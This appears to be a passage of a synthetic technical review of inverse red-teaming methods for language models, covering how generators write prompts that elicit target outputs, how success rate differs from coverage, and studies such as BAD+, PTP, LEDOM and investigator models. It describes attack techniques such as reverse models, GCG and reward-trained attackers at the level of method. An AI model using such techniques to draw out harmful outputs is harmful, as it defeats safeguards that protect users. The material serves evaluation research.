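# Generating prompts from target outputs, and whether they fairly sample what red teams could find

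## The inverse problem, and what a fair sample of prompts would be

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before a malicious attacker does. Testers usually attack a language model, called the *target model*, with text. They write inputs, called prompts, that might make the model insult a user, invent a fact or give out instructions that its developer wanted it to withhold. People once wrote nearly all such prompts by hand, but a second language model, the *generating model* or "generator", now does much of this work. It can write thousands of prompts in the time a person needs to write a few. A *judge*, which can be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases or another language model, then marks each response as a failure or not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, allow for all three kinds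 of judge.

They also separate two uses of red teaming. Sometimes it serves as an existence proof, where one bad response is enough to show that the model can produce it, without any statistics. At other times testers count the failures and draw conclusions about how safe the model is. The counts support such conclusions only if the prompts are a sample from some population, and red-team studies often leave that population unclear.

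Inverse methods make the difficulty greater. Ordinary red teaming works forwards, from a prompt to the model's response. An inverse method starts with an unwanted response, the *target output*, and produces prompts likely to lead to it. It can find failures that forward testing might need millions of tries to find. But because it chooses prompts for their effect, we can't assume they resemble what a person would have tried.

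### Why a language model runs only one way

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This is the *elicitation probability* of the prompt for that response. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can compute it in a single pass through the model. The model does not output the reverse, p(x|y), which is the probability of each prompt given the response. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) attributes much of the computation that automated attacks need to this one-way design, because they have to search for prompts indirectly. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors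 with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the two directions the forward and backward problems.

Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) × p(x) / p(y)

The probability that a prompt produced a given response, p(x|y), equals the probability that the prompt yields that response, p(y|x), times the probability of the prompt before anyone saw the response, p(x), divided by the overall probability of the response, p(y). Here p(x) is the *prior over prompts* and p(x|y) is the *posterior over prompts*. Since p(y) is the same for every prompt, the posterior is proportional to p(y|x) times p(x).

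Bayes' rule is hard to use here because it requires p(y), which is the sum of p(y|x) × p(x) over every possible prompt x. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts that are only twenty tokens long. One way to avoid the sum is to train an inverse model, which takes an output and generates prompts that could have led to it.

The prior is a separate problem, because the target model has no record of which users send which prompts. Li and colleagues use the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt as text. This usefully makes a fluent sentence likelier than gibberish, but it doesn't measure how often users send a given prompt.

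### What counts as the target output

A target output can be an exact string, an opening phrase, or any response that meets a written description, and the choice changes what p(y|x) measures.

For an exact string, the product above is all we need to compute. This is precise and takes little compute, but an exact string is usually too narrow a target, since a model that can insult a user in one sentence can do so in many others. For an opening phrase, the product covers only the first few tokens, and the rest of the response can be anything. The opening may therefore be a poor guide to the whole response, which may begin agreeably and then decline, or begin with a refusal and then comply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for automated red teaming, includes the second pattern as one of three tests that a judge should pass.

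When the target is a written description, the elicitation probability covers every response that fits it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it as the probability that a response sampled from the model shows the behaviour. Estimating it takes many samples and a judge to mark them. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which they could compute directly, but they grant that this may not reflect how often the model gives useful instructions. Li and colleagues use both kinds of target. In "string elicitation" the response must match a string exactly, and in "rubric elicitation" a second model scores the response against a criterion in plain language.

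### The prompt someone typed, and any prompt that works

Suppose a user complains about a chatbot by posting an ugly response without the prompt, and the developer wants to know whether the complaint is genuine. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case and defines two tasks. *Exact inversion* means reconstructing the exact prompt x the user typed. *Weak inversion* means finding any prompt x′ that makes the response y at least as probable as x does, so that p(y|x′) ≥ p(y|x).

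The gap between the tasks is large. After a direct request for an insult, the small model GPT-2 assigned the output "Your face is ugly" a probability of zero to three decimal places. The probability was slightly higher, about six in a million, after the statement "Your face is pretty". It reached 0.391 after a scrambled string that a search program had found and no user would have typed.

Skapars and colleagues then ran several searches on 30 short exchanges. The best one started from copies of the target output and achieved weak inversion in 99% of cases. Exact inversion stayed at 0% in every setting, including runs of 2,400 minutes on a somewhat larger set. In most of the settings where the starting prompts resembled the originals, searching made them slightly less similar. A prompt can therefore work very well and carry almost no information about what people type. The sample is small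 and the models are old, but this logic does not depend on either.

Exact inversion becomes feasible when the investigator sees more than text. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) defined the problem as recovering a hidden prompt from the model's next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir et al., 2025) used those probabilities over several steps of the response and raised exact recovery in one case from 17% to 60%. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports perfect recovery of 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's internal activations.

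A red team that starts from an imagined output has no such traces to work from, because no original prompt exists. It has only the text, and the relation between prompts and text is many-to-many, as Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PTP*. They therefore define inversion as finding any prompt whose response comes close enough to the target y. In a harmless example from Li and colleagues, a model will produce "over the lazy dog" if the prompt asks it to repeat those words, and also if the prompt is the first half of the sentence. Both prompts are correct answers, and a method that returns one of them doesn't show how many others exist.

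### Three prompts and four ways to sample them

A small example shows what prompts generated from a target output could be a sample of. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives only three prompts, and the target output is any response that insults the customer. The first prompt, a plain question about a late parcel, makes up 90% of traffic and elicits an insult with probability 0.001. The second, an angry message that baits the chatbot to answer in kind, makes up 9% of traffic and elicits an insult with probability 0.02. The third, a request to finish a scene from an old comedy in which a shopkeeper quarrels with a customer, makes up 1% of traffic and elicits an insult with probability 0.9.

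Multiplying each prompt's prior by its elicitation probability gives 0.0009 for the parcel question, 0.0018 for the baiting message and 0.0090 for the comedy scene. These add up to 0.0117, the overall chance of an insult. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. For comparison, suppose that human testers spend 15% of their attempts on the parcel question, 80% on the baiting message and 5% on the comedy scene, since they would try baiting first and might hardly think of old comedies.

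| | Elicitation probability | Ordinary use (the prior) | Posterior | Best elicitor only | Testers (supposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel question | 0.001 | 90% | 7.7% | 0% | 15% |
| Baiting message | 0.02 | 9% | 15.4% | 0% | 80% |
| Comedy scene | 0.9 | 1% | 76.9% | 100% | 5% |
| Chance that one prompt, drawn this way, yields an insult | | 1.2% | 70% | 90% | 6.1% |

The chatbot is the same in every column, and the failure rate runs from about 1% to 90%.

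*Ordinary use* is the right thing to sample for someone who wants to know what will happen after release. Jones and colleagues distinguish worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the queries that arrive, from aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of those queries produces the behaviour. With a hundred customers drawn from the prior, the chance of at least one insult is 69%. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. In their misuse experiments, both came from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful only, so even the queries representing deployment were written by a model rather than collected from users. An ordinary model may decline to write such queries, which also distorts the sample.

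The *posterior* instead gives the probability that the customer wrote each prompt, given that an insult occurred. It depends on the prior as much as on the chatbot. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* sets up its problem with a distribution proportional only to each prompt's expected harm score, which in effect treats all prompts as equally common beforehand. Under that distribution, the comedy scene would make up about 98% of the sample instead of 77%. The *best elicitor* is the limiting case, where only the most effective prompt remains.

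The *tester distribution* consists of the prompts that a stated group of adversarial testers would try, each weighted by how often they would try it. The group must be stated because a dozen chemists under contract would not try the same things as the general public. The distribution includes all attempts, whether or not they succeed. It can't be calculated from the target model because it depends on what people do. Using it as the prior in Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the testers' successes. In the example, the baiting message makes up four fifths of their attempts but only about a quarter of their successes.

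*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a generator matches the posterior, which at least has a formula. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of log-ratios between two distributions that is zero when they agree. Forward KL averages over the true posterior and grows when the generator rarely or never produces part of it. Reverse KL averages over the generator's samples and grows when these are rare under the posterior. A generator that wrote only comedy scenes would have a reverse KL of just 0.26, because everything it writes is realistic. Because it misses two of the three prompts altogether, its forward KL would be infinite, or 11.3 with the paper's cap of 50 on any single item.

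Their benchmark tests a simpler task than writing prompts. It fixes the prompt and measures how well methods sample the rare *responses* that show some behaviour, such as profanity, which a text pattern can detect. The target is a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from which the researchers drew a billion responses to obtain true posterior samples. Across 21 tasks, methods that use little compute, such as writing a special instruction, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, still far from the posterior. Fine-tuning on true examples matched them after roughly a million runs and kept improving, but finding those examples takes the computation that such methods should avoid. No method was both efficient and faithful to the posterior. These results are indirect evidence about prompts, though Xun and colleagues expect methods that fail here to struggle on harder versions of the task.

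### Success rate and coverage

Most red-team studies report none of these distances. They report an *attack success rate*. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a behaviour y, a red-teaming method g and a target model f. The method writes N test prompts x₁ to x_N, the target model answers each with up to T tokens (512 in HarmBench), and a classifier c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not:

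ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

The target model answers by greedy decoding, taking the most likely token at every step, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. Suppose the model answers the comedy scene with an insult and the other two prompts civilly. A hundred light rewordings of the comedy scene would then score 100%, while a set with one prompt of each kind would score 33%. The formula averages over prompts without measuring how much they differ, so a method can raise its score by producing less varied prompts. HarmBench has testers look for 510 widely varied behaviours, from cybercrime to copyright, but that variety doesn't show how many different kinds of prompt lead to each behaviour.

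A success rate also depends on the unit it counts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that many published rates are shares of attack *goals*, where a goal counts as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. In one comparison they examine, one method was scored on a single response per goal and the other on the best of 392. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. By that standard, the baiting message is almost certain to succeed and the parcel question succeeds about a third of the time, even though the chatbot is the same.

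Judges add errors of their own. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge that is right on 80% of each system's responses can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it misses more failures than it wrongly flags in the first system and does the reverse in the second.

*Coverage* is how much of the tester distribution, or of the distinct kinds of failure in it, a prompt set reaches. The success rate does not measure this. The hundred comedy scenes cover 5% of the hypothetical testers' attempts and one of the three kinds of prompt, while a single baiting message covers 80% of the attempts. Xun and colleagues instead use the word to mean closeness to the posterior in forward KL. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories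 a run triggers, and reports this separately from the rate at which the run discovers failures. A run that triggers all six has covered the researchers' list, which may not include what testers would think of.

Low coverage matters in practice because developers train their models on the attacks that red teams find. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads), argues that evaluations should report coverage alongside success rate, since a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to attacks that already worked. It cites an experiment in which developers added machine-written attacks to a model's safety training. The attacks clustered on two templates, and after the training an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

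A set of prompts generated from target outputs can be understood in three ways. On the sampling view, the set should follow the posterior, so that each prompt appears in proportion to the probability that it produced the target output. On the search view, which *Red-Bandit* (2025) states as a formula, the aim is to find the one prompt that maximises a harm score, regardless of how common it is. On the descriptive view, the set mainly records what its generator tends to write, and any claim about human testers needs evidence from them.

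## The case for sampling: models trained to run from output to input

The sampling view is most appealing where testers run out of ideas. A tester who works forwards has to choose which attacks to try, such as a false premise, a role-playing game or a request in a second language, and will miss any failure those attacks don't trigger. An inverse model doesn't need a list of attacks. Given an insult as the target output, it writes whatever its training text makes likely before an insult, which might be a family quarrel or an old comedy that no tester had in mind.

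Because the model learned from ordinary writing, its prompts tend to read like ordinary writing. A model trained on conversations would assign almost no probability to the scrambled string that made GPT-2 produce "Your face is ugly". If the model has learned the posterior well, its samples also show how common each cause is, so a developer can address the most common causes first.

Inverse models also save computation. A search program starts again for every new target output, while an inverse model does most of its computation during training and can then write prompts for thousands of targets. Statisticians call this amortised inference. Li and colleagues compare it to how they train investigator models, which learn to write prompts that elicit a given behaviour.

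### How a backward model gives a prompt its probability

Suppose the prompt is "Where is my parcel?" and the chatbot's response is y. A backward model reads the response and predicts the last token of the prompt, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. For a prompt of n tokens:

p(x|y) = p(xₙ|y) × p(xₙ₋₁|xₙ, y) × … × p(x₁|x₂, …, xₙ, y)

The first factor is the probability that the text before the response ended in a question mark. The next is the probability that "parcel" came before the question mark, and the last is the probability that the prompt began with "Where". Each factor is an ordinary prediction of one token, so developers can reverse the tokens in their training text and train a standard language model on the result. To generate a prompt, they give the model a reversed response, let it continue, and reverse the continuation. Each step only compares the tokens in the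 vocabulary, whereas Bayes' rule needed a sum over every possible prompt.

An inverse model can also read the response and then write the prompt from first token to last. The chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into a product of single-token probabilities, holds in either direction.

The formula has no separate term for the prior p(x), which comes from how often each prompt occurs in the training data. The owner of the shop's chatbot could train a backward model on a log of 10,000 ordinary exchanges. About 117 of them would contain an insult, and 90 of those would follow the comedy scene. Given an insult, the model would reach its lowest training error by giving the comedy scene a probability of 77%, which is the scene's share of the posterior for ordinary use.

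The inverse model's prior depends on who wrote the prompts in the log, so the same chatbot yields a different inverse model with a different log. If the three prompts occur equally often in the log, the model gives the comedy scene even more weight. If the log records the human testers' attempts, the model learns the distribution of their successes.

An owner who knows the right prior can correct for the wrong one by weighting each sampled prompt by its true share of traffic divided by its share of the log. But weighting can't correct for a prompt that is never sampled. With the balanced log, the parcel question makes up about one sample in 920, so a hundred samples have only a 10% chance of including it.

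### From tweets to targeted replies

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an early inverse model, the Reverse Dialogue Generator. Their target was a public chatbot that its developers had trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They treated it as a black box that they could message but not inspect. They collected 160,000 tweets, recorded the chatbot's reply to each, and trained a second network to predict the tweet from the reply. At this point the second network was a sampler whose prior was what Twitter users write.

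They then altered it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. For a target reply O*, the generator wrote an input I, the chatbot gave its reply D(I), and the reward measured how similar the reply was to the target. The quantity to maximise was the average reward over the inputs that the generator writes:

J = E[Sim(O*, D(I))]

Their training method, policy gradient, raises the probability of inputs that earn a high reward. The objective has no term for how likely people are to send an input, so a generator could maximise it by writing the single most effective input every time. This training therefore moves the model away from the posterior and towards that one input, and only the earlier training on tweets keeps the inputs it writes close to ordinary language.

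In one test the target replies were real tweets of seven to ten words. The researchers sent the chatbot the messages that people had answered with those tweets, and its replies had an average similarity of 0.566 to the targets. Inputs from the generator before reinforcement learning did about as well, at 0.559, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 0.588. Most of the improvement came from having the generator propose 200 inputs for each target and keeping the one whose reply came closest, which raised the average to 0.726.

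With that selection, roughly 80% to 100% of targets reached a similarity of 0.5. But the measure gives high scores easily. It averages the word vectors in each sentence (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings) and compares the averages. It rated "i'm sure she'll be fine" and "i'm sure she'll be a good one" as 0.946 alike. Liu and colleagues describe the generated inputs as smooth and natural, which fits their example "you weren't invited" better than "neither ready pls". The targets were everyday remarks, so the experiment showed that inversion was possible but not that it finds harmful failures.

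### Learning from people who were trying to cause harm

*Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to unsafe responses. It used 38,472 messages, each with the chatbot's reply, from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a collection of 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to draw offensive replies from chatbots. Because the crowdworkers were trying to cause failures, the collection is close to a sample from a tester distribution.

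Zhang and colleagues trained on only part of this data. They drew ten replies to each message from each of three chatbots, Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2, and kept the 14,302 messages (37%) that produced an unsafe reply at least half the time with all three. In the shop example, only the comedy scene would pass this filter. The filter suited their goal of generating effective prompts, but it removed the information about how often testers try things that rarely work.

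They then fine-tuned DialoGPT to predict a message from its reply, and gave it one reply from each chatbot for every message they had kept. Of the 42,906 new messages it generated, 22,069 (51%) passed the same filter. After further rounds aimed at rare categories, the finished dataset, BAD+, contained 122,692 messages, with more than 3,000 in each of twelve categories.

The extra rounds were necessary because the model reproduced the imbalance of its training data. When it worked from replies of every kind, only 0.3% of its messages were about medicine. The share rose to 5% when the researchers gave it replies to medical messages, and to 19% when they added a category label.

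Zhang and colleagues found that an inverse model wrote more varied prompts than a generator trained to write attacks without seeing a reply. In equal numbers of messages from each, 79% of the inverse model's four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 66% of the other generator's. The figure for crowdworkers was 86%. Among the hundred noun phrases most likely to draw unsafe replies, 53 of the inverse model's were absent from BAD, compared with 16 of the other generator's. Much of this variety probably comes from the replies, since a different reply leads to a different message.

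Zhang and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to make the messages more effective. Rearranged, the rule reads:

p(x|y) / p(x) = p(y|x) / p(y)

Since p(y) is fixed, a message with a high ratio on the left also has a high elicitation probability. The researchers estimated p(x|y) with the inverse model and p(x) with an ordinary language model, and favoured tokens that raised the ratio. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 63% to 73%, and perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, rose from 26 to 31. Dividing by p(x) reduces the weight of common messages, so the method becomes more effective by giving up part of the prior.

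A developer who wants to repair a model may accept that trade-off. Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT gave unsafe replies to 47.5% of a mixed set of test messages. Fine-tuning it to change the subject in response to highly effective messages lowered the rate to 17.4%, while using the same number of less effective messages lowered it to 20.7%. These rates depend on two automatic classifiers, which correctly labeled 86 of the 100 replies that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand.

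Inverse models, which are fine-tuned on pairs with the prompt and response swapped, are also used outside red teaming, in a method called instruction backtranslation. Developers have an inverse model write the instruction that each good passage from the web would answer, then train a chatbot on the best pairs. An inverse model made for this purpose has a prior over helpful exchanges, so it would need different data before it could help a red team much.

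### Language models that read documents backwards

Training on pairs requires a record of who sent each message. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, avoided this requirement by training a 160-million-parameter language model on text in reverse token order. Any document can serve as training data for such a model. Given a toxic sentence, the model generates text likely to come before it.

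Pfau and colleagues used these proposals to guide a beam search, a procedure that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most promising. They looked for prompts that gave toxic sentences a high probability under Pythia-160M, a small model that runs forwards. Their prompts did better by that measure than those from GCG, the leading attack of the time, which uses the target model's gradients to change a prompt token by token. They also transferred better to another model, Llama 2, probably because GCG fits its strings to the quirks of one model, while a reverse model draws on patterns in the kind of text both targets learned from. The comparison doesn't show how well plain sampling works, because the beam search also selected for effectiveness. Pfau and colleagues mention the "inherent difficulty of reverse prediction".

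Reverse models have since also been used to help choose between answers. In Time-Reversed Language Models (TRLMs), from 2024, a forward model writes several answers, and the reverse model scores how easily the question can be recovered from each one. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, credit TRLM as their inspiration and scale the idea up. They trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters on 435 billion tokens: 284 billion of general text, 102 billion of mathematics and 48 billion of code. For comparison, they trained forward models with the same design on the same data.

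The reverse models learned more slowly and ended with a higher error, probably because forward patterns are easier for a model of limited size to learn. Yin and colleagues argue instead that earlier words give more information about a later word than the reverse. That can't be true on average over a whole text, because the chain rule makes the total uncertainty equal in both directions. They acknowledge this when they say that both kinds of model have the same theoretical optimum. The larger reverse model also scored 39% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 57% for its forward counterpart. Yin and colleagues caution that such tests suit forward models and may understate what a reverse model can do.

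They also show when inversion should be easy. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about the prompt, H(Y) for the uncertainty about the response, and H(X|Y) for the uncertainty about the prompt that remains once the response is known. Then:

H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

Guessing the prompt from the response is easier than guessing the response from the prompt when responses vary more than prompts, as they do when a short question has a long answer. But red teams often work from only a few words, such as the opening of a response. Far more prompts could produce those few words than a full response, so the inverse model must cover a wider range of prompts with less information.

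LEDOM's outputs show what a model trained on documents treats as a prompt. Given a sentence about why Mike gave up his job to start a business, it wrote his life story up to that point. Given a worked answer about eating three eggs a day, it wrote the arithmetic question. Given a closing line congratulating the reader on learning to make drugs, it wrote detailed instructions for making a fictional drug. Yin and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards do not carry over to reverse generation.

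The drug example also illustrates a problem for red teaming. In documents, the text before a harmful sentence is often harmful too. A developer who wants to know whether an innocent-looking request can trigger harm learns little from a prompt that already contains it. Zhang and colleagues' messages had a milder form of this problem. Those in BAD+ had an average toxicity score of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the crowdworkers' messages they were based on.

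### Training on the target model's own outputs

A reverse model trained on documents learns what people tend to write before an insult, rather than which prompts make a particular chatbot produce one. The prior and the elicitation probability in its posterior both come from the documents, so the elicitation probability may be quite wrong for the chatbot under test.

Suhail and colleagues address this with previous-token prediction (PTP), which needs only text from the target model. For each token in the target model's vocabulary, they have the target model write a sequence of up to 256 tokens that begins with that token. They reverse these sequences and train a new model from scratch to continue them, with fresh sequences in every round. Then they fine-tune the new model on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and GPT models, paired with the target model's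 responses. To invert a new response, they reverse it and give it to the new model, which writes the prompt backwards. Sampling several times gives several candidate prompts.

This procedure creates an unusual prior. In each round, every token in the vocabulary opens one sequence, so a rare fragment of a word opens as many sequences as "The". The target model's probabilities determine the rest of each sequence. Fine-tuning shifts the prior towards what ShareGPT contributors ask, but 400 prompts can represent only a small part of that.

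On 100 other ShareGPT prompts, PTP had an exact-match score of 65% for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and 35% for the base version, which lacks the same training to follow instructions. The score fell to 17% when the inverse model trained on Qwen was given responses from Llama 2 7B. The reconstructed prompts were still similar in meaning to the originals, perhaps because a chatbot's answer often repeats the terms of the question.

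Suhail and colleagues define an exact match as a recovered prompt that is identical to the original. Such a prompt shares all its tokens with the original, so the average token overlap can't be lower than the exact-match rate. Yet for the chat model they report 64.8% for exact matches and 63.6% for overlap. The first figure may count matching tokens instead of whole prompts. If so, PTP did not recover two thirds of the prompts word for word.

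### Why recovering the original prompt is a different goal

PTP belongs to a field usually concerned with whether prompts can be kept secret. In *Language Model Inversion*, for example, the hidden prompt is one that a service places before the user's text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the text of the response instead of next-token probabilities. Its system, Inv²A, trains a small encoder to turn a response into internal representations, which the unchanged target model decodes into a prompt. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the target model's weights.

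Researchers score a recovered prompt by how closely it resembles the original. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, token F1 measures the overlap in tokens, and cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of meaning. Inv²A improved on earlier methods by an average of 4.77 BLEU points across nine datasets. The scores can disagree sharply. When Ye and colleagues tested output2prompt, an earlier method, on hidden developer instructions, its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 91%, but none matched the original exactly.

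A red team needs to know how often a prompt elicits the bad output, but all these scores measure how closely it resembles the original prompt. Suppose a customer got an insult from the shop's chatbot with the baiting message, and an inverse model returns the comedy scene. The comedy scene scores close to zero for likeness, although it elicits insults 45 times as often as the baiting message and points to a fault that the owner didn't know about. A copy of the baiting message that drops one important word could score highly and elicit no insults.

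Suhail and colleagues provide evidence that a method can achieve one kind of success without the other. They sent each recovered prompt back to Qwen3-0.6B and compared the new response with the original. Alongside PTP, they tested a version of output2prompt trained on the same 400 ShareGPT prompts, and reverse prompt engineering, in which a language model repeatedly revises candidate prompts until they reproduce the response.

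| Method | Cosine similarity of recovered prompt to original | Cosine similarity of new response to original |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token prediction | 86% | 88% |
| Output2prompt (400 prompts) | 87% | 71% |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 65% | 89% |

Output2prompt generated the prompts most similar to the originals, but those prompts produced the responses least similar to the original responses. Reverse prompt engineering generated the least similar prompts and got the most similar responses, although its figures are uncertain by about nine points and its responses rarely matched the originals in wording. A red team that chose its tool by prompt recovery would therefore have picked the one that was worst at reproducing the original responses.

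The response score, like an attack success rate, does not measure coverage. A method could return the same kind of prompt for every insult and still score well.

### When harmful exchanges are rare

An inverse model can learn what precedes a failure only if its training data contain something like that failure. If a chatbot insults one user in 100,000, a log of a million exchanges holds about ten insults. If dozens of kinds of prompt can lead to an insult, ten examples are too few to show what share of insults each kind produces. This limitation matters because red teams most need help finding rare failures.

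Reverse language models trained on documents can draw on human writing instead of chatbot logs. Insults may be rare in those logs, but they are common in novels and online arguments, so the training data includes many examples of what leads up to one. This helps less with failures that have few counterparts in human writing, such as a chatbot revealing its hidden instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data their method needs. They picked 128 pairs at random from BAD, trained an inverse model on them and used it to write three new messages for each reply. The new messages drew unsafe replies 26% of the time, barely more than the original messages' 25%. They kept the new messages that worked at least 30% of the time, added them to the training data and trained again. After repeating these steps three times, they had over 1,000 different messages with an average success rate close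 to 50%.

This is good evidence that an inverse model can start from few examples, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because the 128 messages came from crowdworkers who were already attacking chatbots and succeeding a quarter of the time. Each round also discarded messages that rarely worked, so the final collection no longer reflected how often the crowdworkers tried each kind of message.

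The target model can generate as much text for PTP as the researchers want, but generating more text doesn't make a rare behaviour a larger share of it. Suhail and colleagues also restricted the target model to its five most likely tokens at every step, so a response that requires a less likely token cannot appear in those sequences.

Liu and colleagues based the reward on the chatbot's reply to each new input, so a generator can learn to elicit a response that no log contains, provided that some of its attempts come close. To speed up training, they set every similarity below 0.5 to zero, so an input whose reply was far from the target received no reward. For a rare failure, nearly all of a new generator's attempts may fall below that threshold, leaving it almost nothing to learn from.

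## Investigator models that learn to elicit a target

A generator can't learn if it never receives a reward. To avoid this, Li and colleagues start training their generator, the investigator model, from an inverse model, so that its first prompts are at least on the right subject. They then score each prompt by how probable it makes the target output, which distinguishes even between prompts that fail. For example, a prompt that gives an insult a one-in-a-million chance scores higher than one that gives it a one-in-a-billion chance.

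The name "investigator" has since also been used for agents that examine a model with a set of tools. These agents don't learn to turn an output into prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours for testing such auditing methods.

In *Atoxia*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) had already used the probability of a target answer as a reward. Their attacker, built on the small model Mistral-7B, reads a harmful answer and writes a question and the opening words of a reply. Its reward is the log-probability that the target model then assigns to the harmful answer. They skipped supervised training because no dataset paired harmful answers with such questions and openings. On held-out requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, single attempts succeeded 73% of the time against Mistral-7B and 18% against Llama 2 7B. Supplying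 the opening makes the task easier, and a customer typing into a chat window usually can't write the chatbot's first words. The success rates also relied on keywords. When attacks trained on Llama 2 were tried on GPT-4o, 41% of single attempts succeeded by the keyword count, but 25% did when a language model judged them.

### The three terms of the objective

Write q(x|y) for the probability that the investigator writes prompt x when given the target output y. Li and colleagues train it to maximise:

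J = E[log p(y|x)] − β₁ × E[log q(x|y)] + β₂ × E[log p(x)]

E is the average over the target outputs and the prompts that the investigator writes for them. The first term is the elicitation reward. The second is entropy, which grows as the investigator spreads its probability over more prompts. The third is fluency, which grows with the probability that the target model assigns to the prompt as text. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much entropy and fluency count relative to the reward. If both were zero, the best investigator for the shop's chatbot would write the comedy scene every time.

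Li and colleagues point out that the best possible investigator samples the posterior when both weights are 1. They do not give the answer for other weights, but it follows from their formula. For a fixed target output, collecting the terms gives:

J = −β₁ × KL(q ‖ q*) + constant

q*(x|y) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

The KL divergence is smallest when q equals q*, so q* is the ideal solution. When β₁ = β₂ = 1, both exponents are 1, so q* is the posterior.

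In their experiment on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, which makes the exponents 1.67 and 0.17. A prompt with ten times the elicitation probability of another then gets 46 times the weight, while one that is ten times as common gets only 1.5 times. In the shop example, the comedy scene's share rises from 77% to 99.7%. The parcel question, which causes one insult in thirteen, falls to about one sample in 40,000.

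For false statements, the weights were 0.2 and 0.1, which gave exponents of 5 and 0.5, so the ideal solution favoured strong elicitors even more. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues report only that β₁ − β₂ was 2. This means β₁ was at least 2 and the exponent on the elicitation probability was at most a half, so the ideal solution would give strong elicitors less probability than the posterior does. In their published abstract, Li and colleagues describe investigators trained to "emulate the posterior distribution over the prompts", but none of the weights they report for the full method would make the ideal solution match that posterior.

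### From swapped pairs to preferences

The investigator first trains as an inverse model, on prompts from a dataset and the target model's most likely response to each. The investigator and the target are both versions of Llama-3.1 8B. The web-text experiment used a million 64-token passages from the FineWeb dataset. After this first stage of training, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but they seldom make the target output highly probable.

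The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a model on comparisons. For each target output the investigator writes several prompts. The researchers compute p(y|x) for each of them and form pairs, in which the winner x_w is the prompt with the higher elicitation probability and the loser x_l is the other. Training then maximises:

log σ( β × [ log q(x_w|y)/r(x_w|y) − log q(x_l|y)/r(x_l|y) ] )

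Here r is a frozen reference model and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the investigator makes the winner more likely, and the loser less likely, than the reference does. A larger β keeps the investigator closer to the reference.

The choice of DPO's reference distribution, r, affects which prompts the investigator samples. To connect DPO with their objective, Li and colleagues treat r as p(x), the target model's own probability for the prompt, but their algorithm uses the investigator from the supervised stage. The ideal result of DPO is then roughly r(x|y) × p(y|x)^(1/β), where r(x|y) already takes the response into account. If the supervised investigator had learned the posterior perfectly, DPO would count the elicitation probability, p(y|x), a second time, and even with β at 1 the result would be proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)².

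For web text, β is 0.1 in the paper's equation but appears to be 0.5 in its pseudocode, so the combined exponent on the elicitation probability would be 11 or 3, respectively. These exponents are approximate because DPO uses only which prompt won and ignores the margin. They still suggest that an investigator at this stage will concentrate on the strongest elicitors, even when training goes as planned. The prior also comes from the prompts in the supervised dataset, and the target model's p(x) has less influence than the objective implies.

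### Repetition, and the rounds that penalise it

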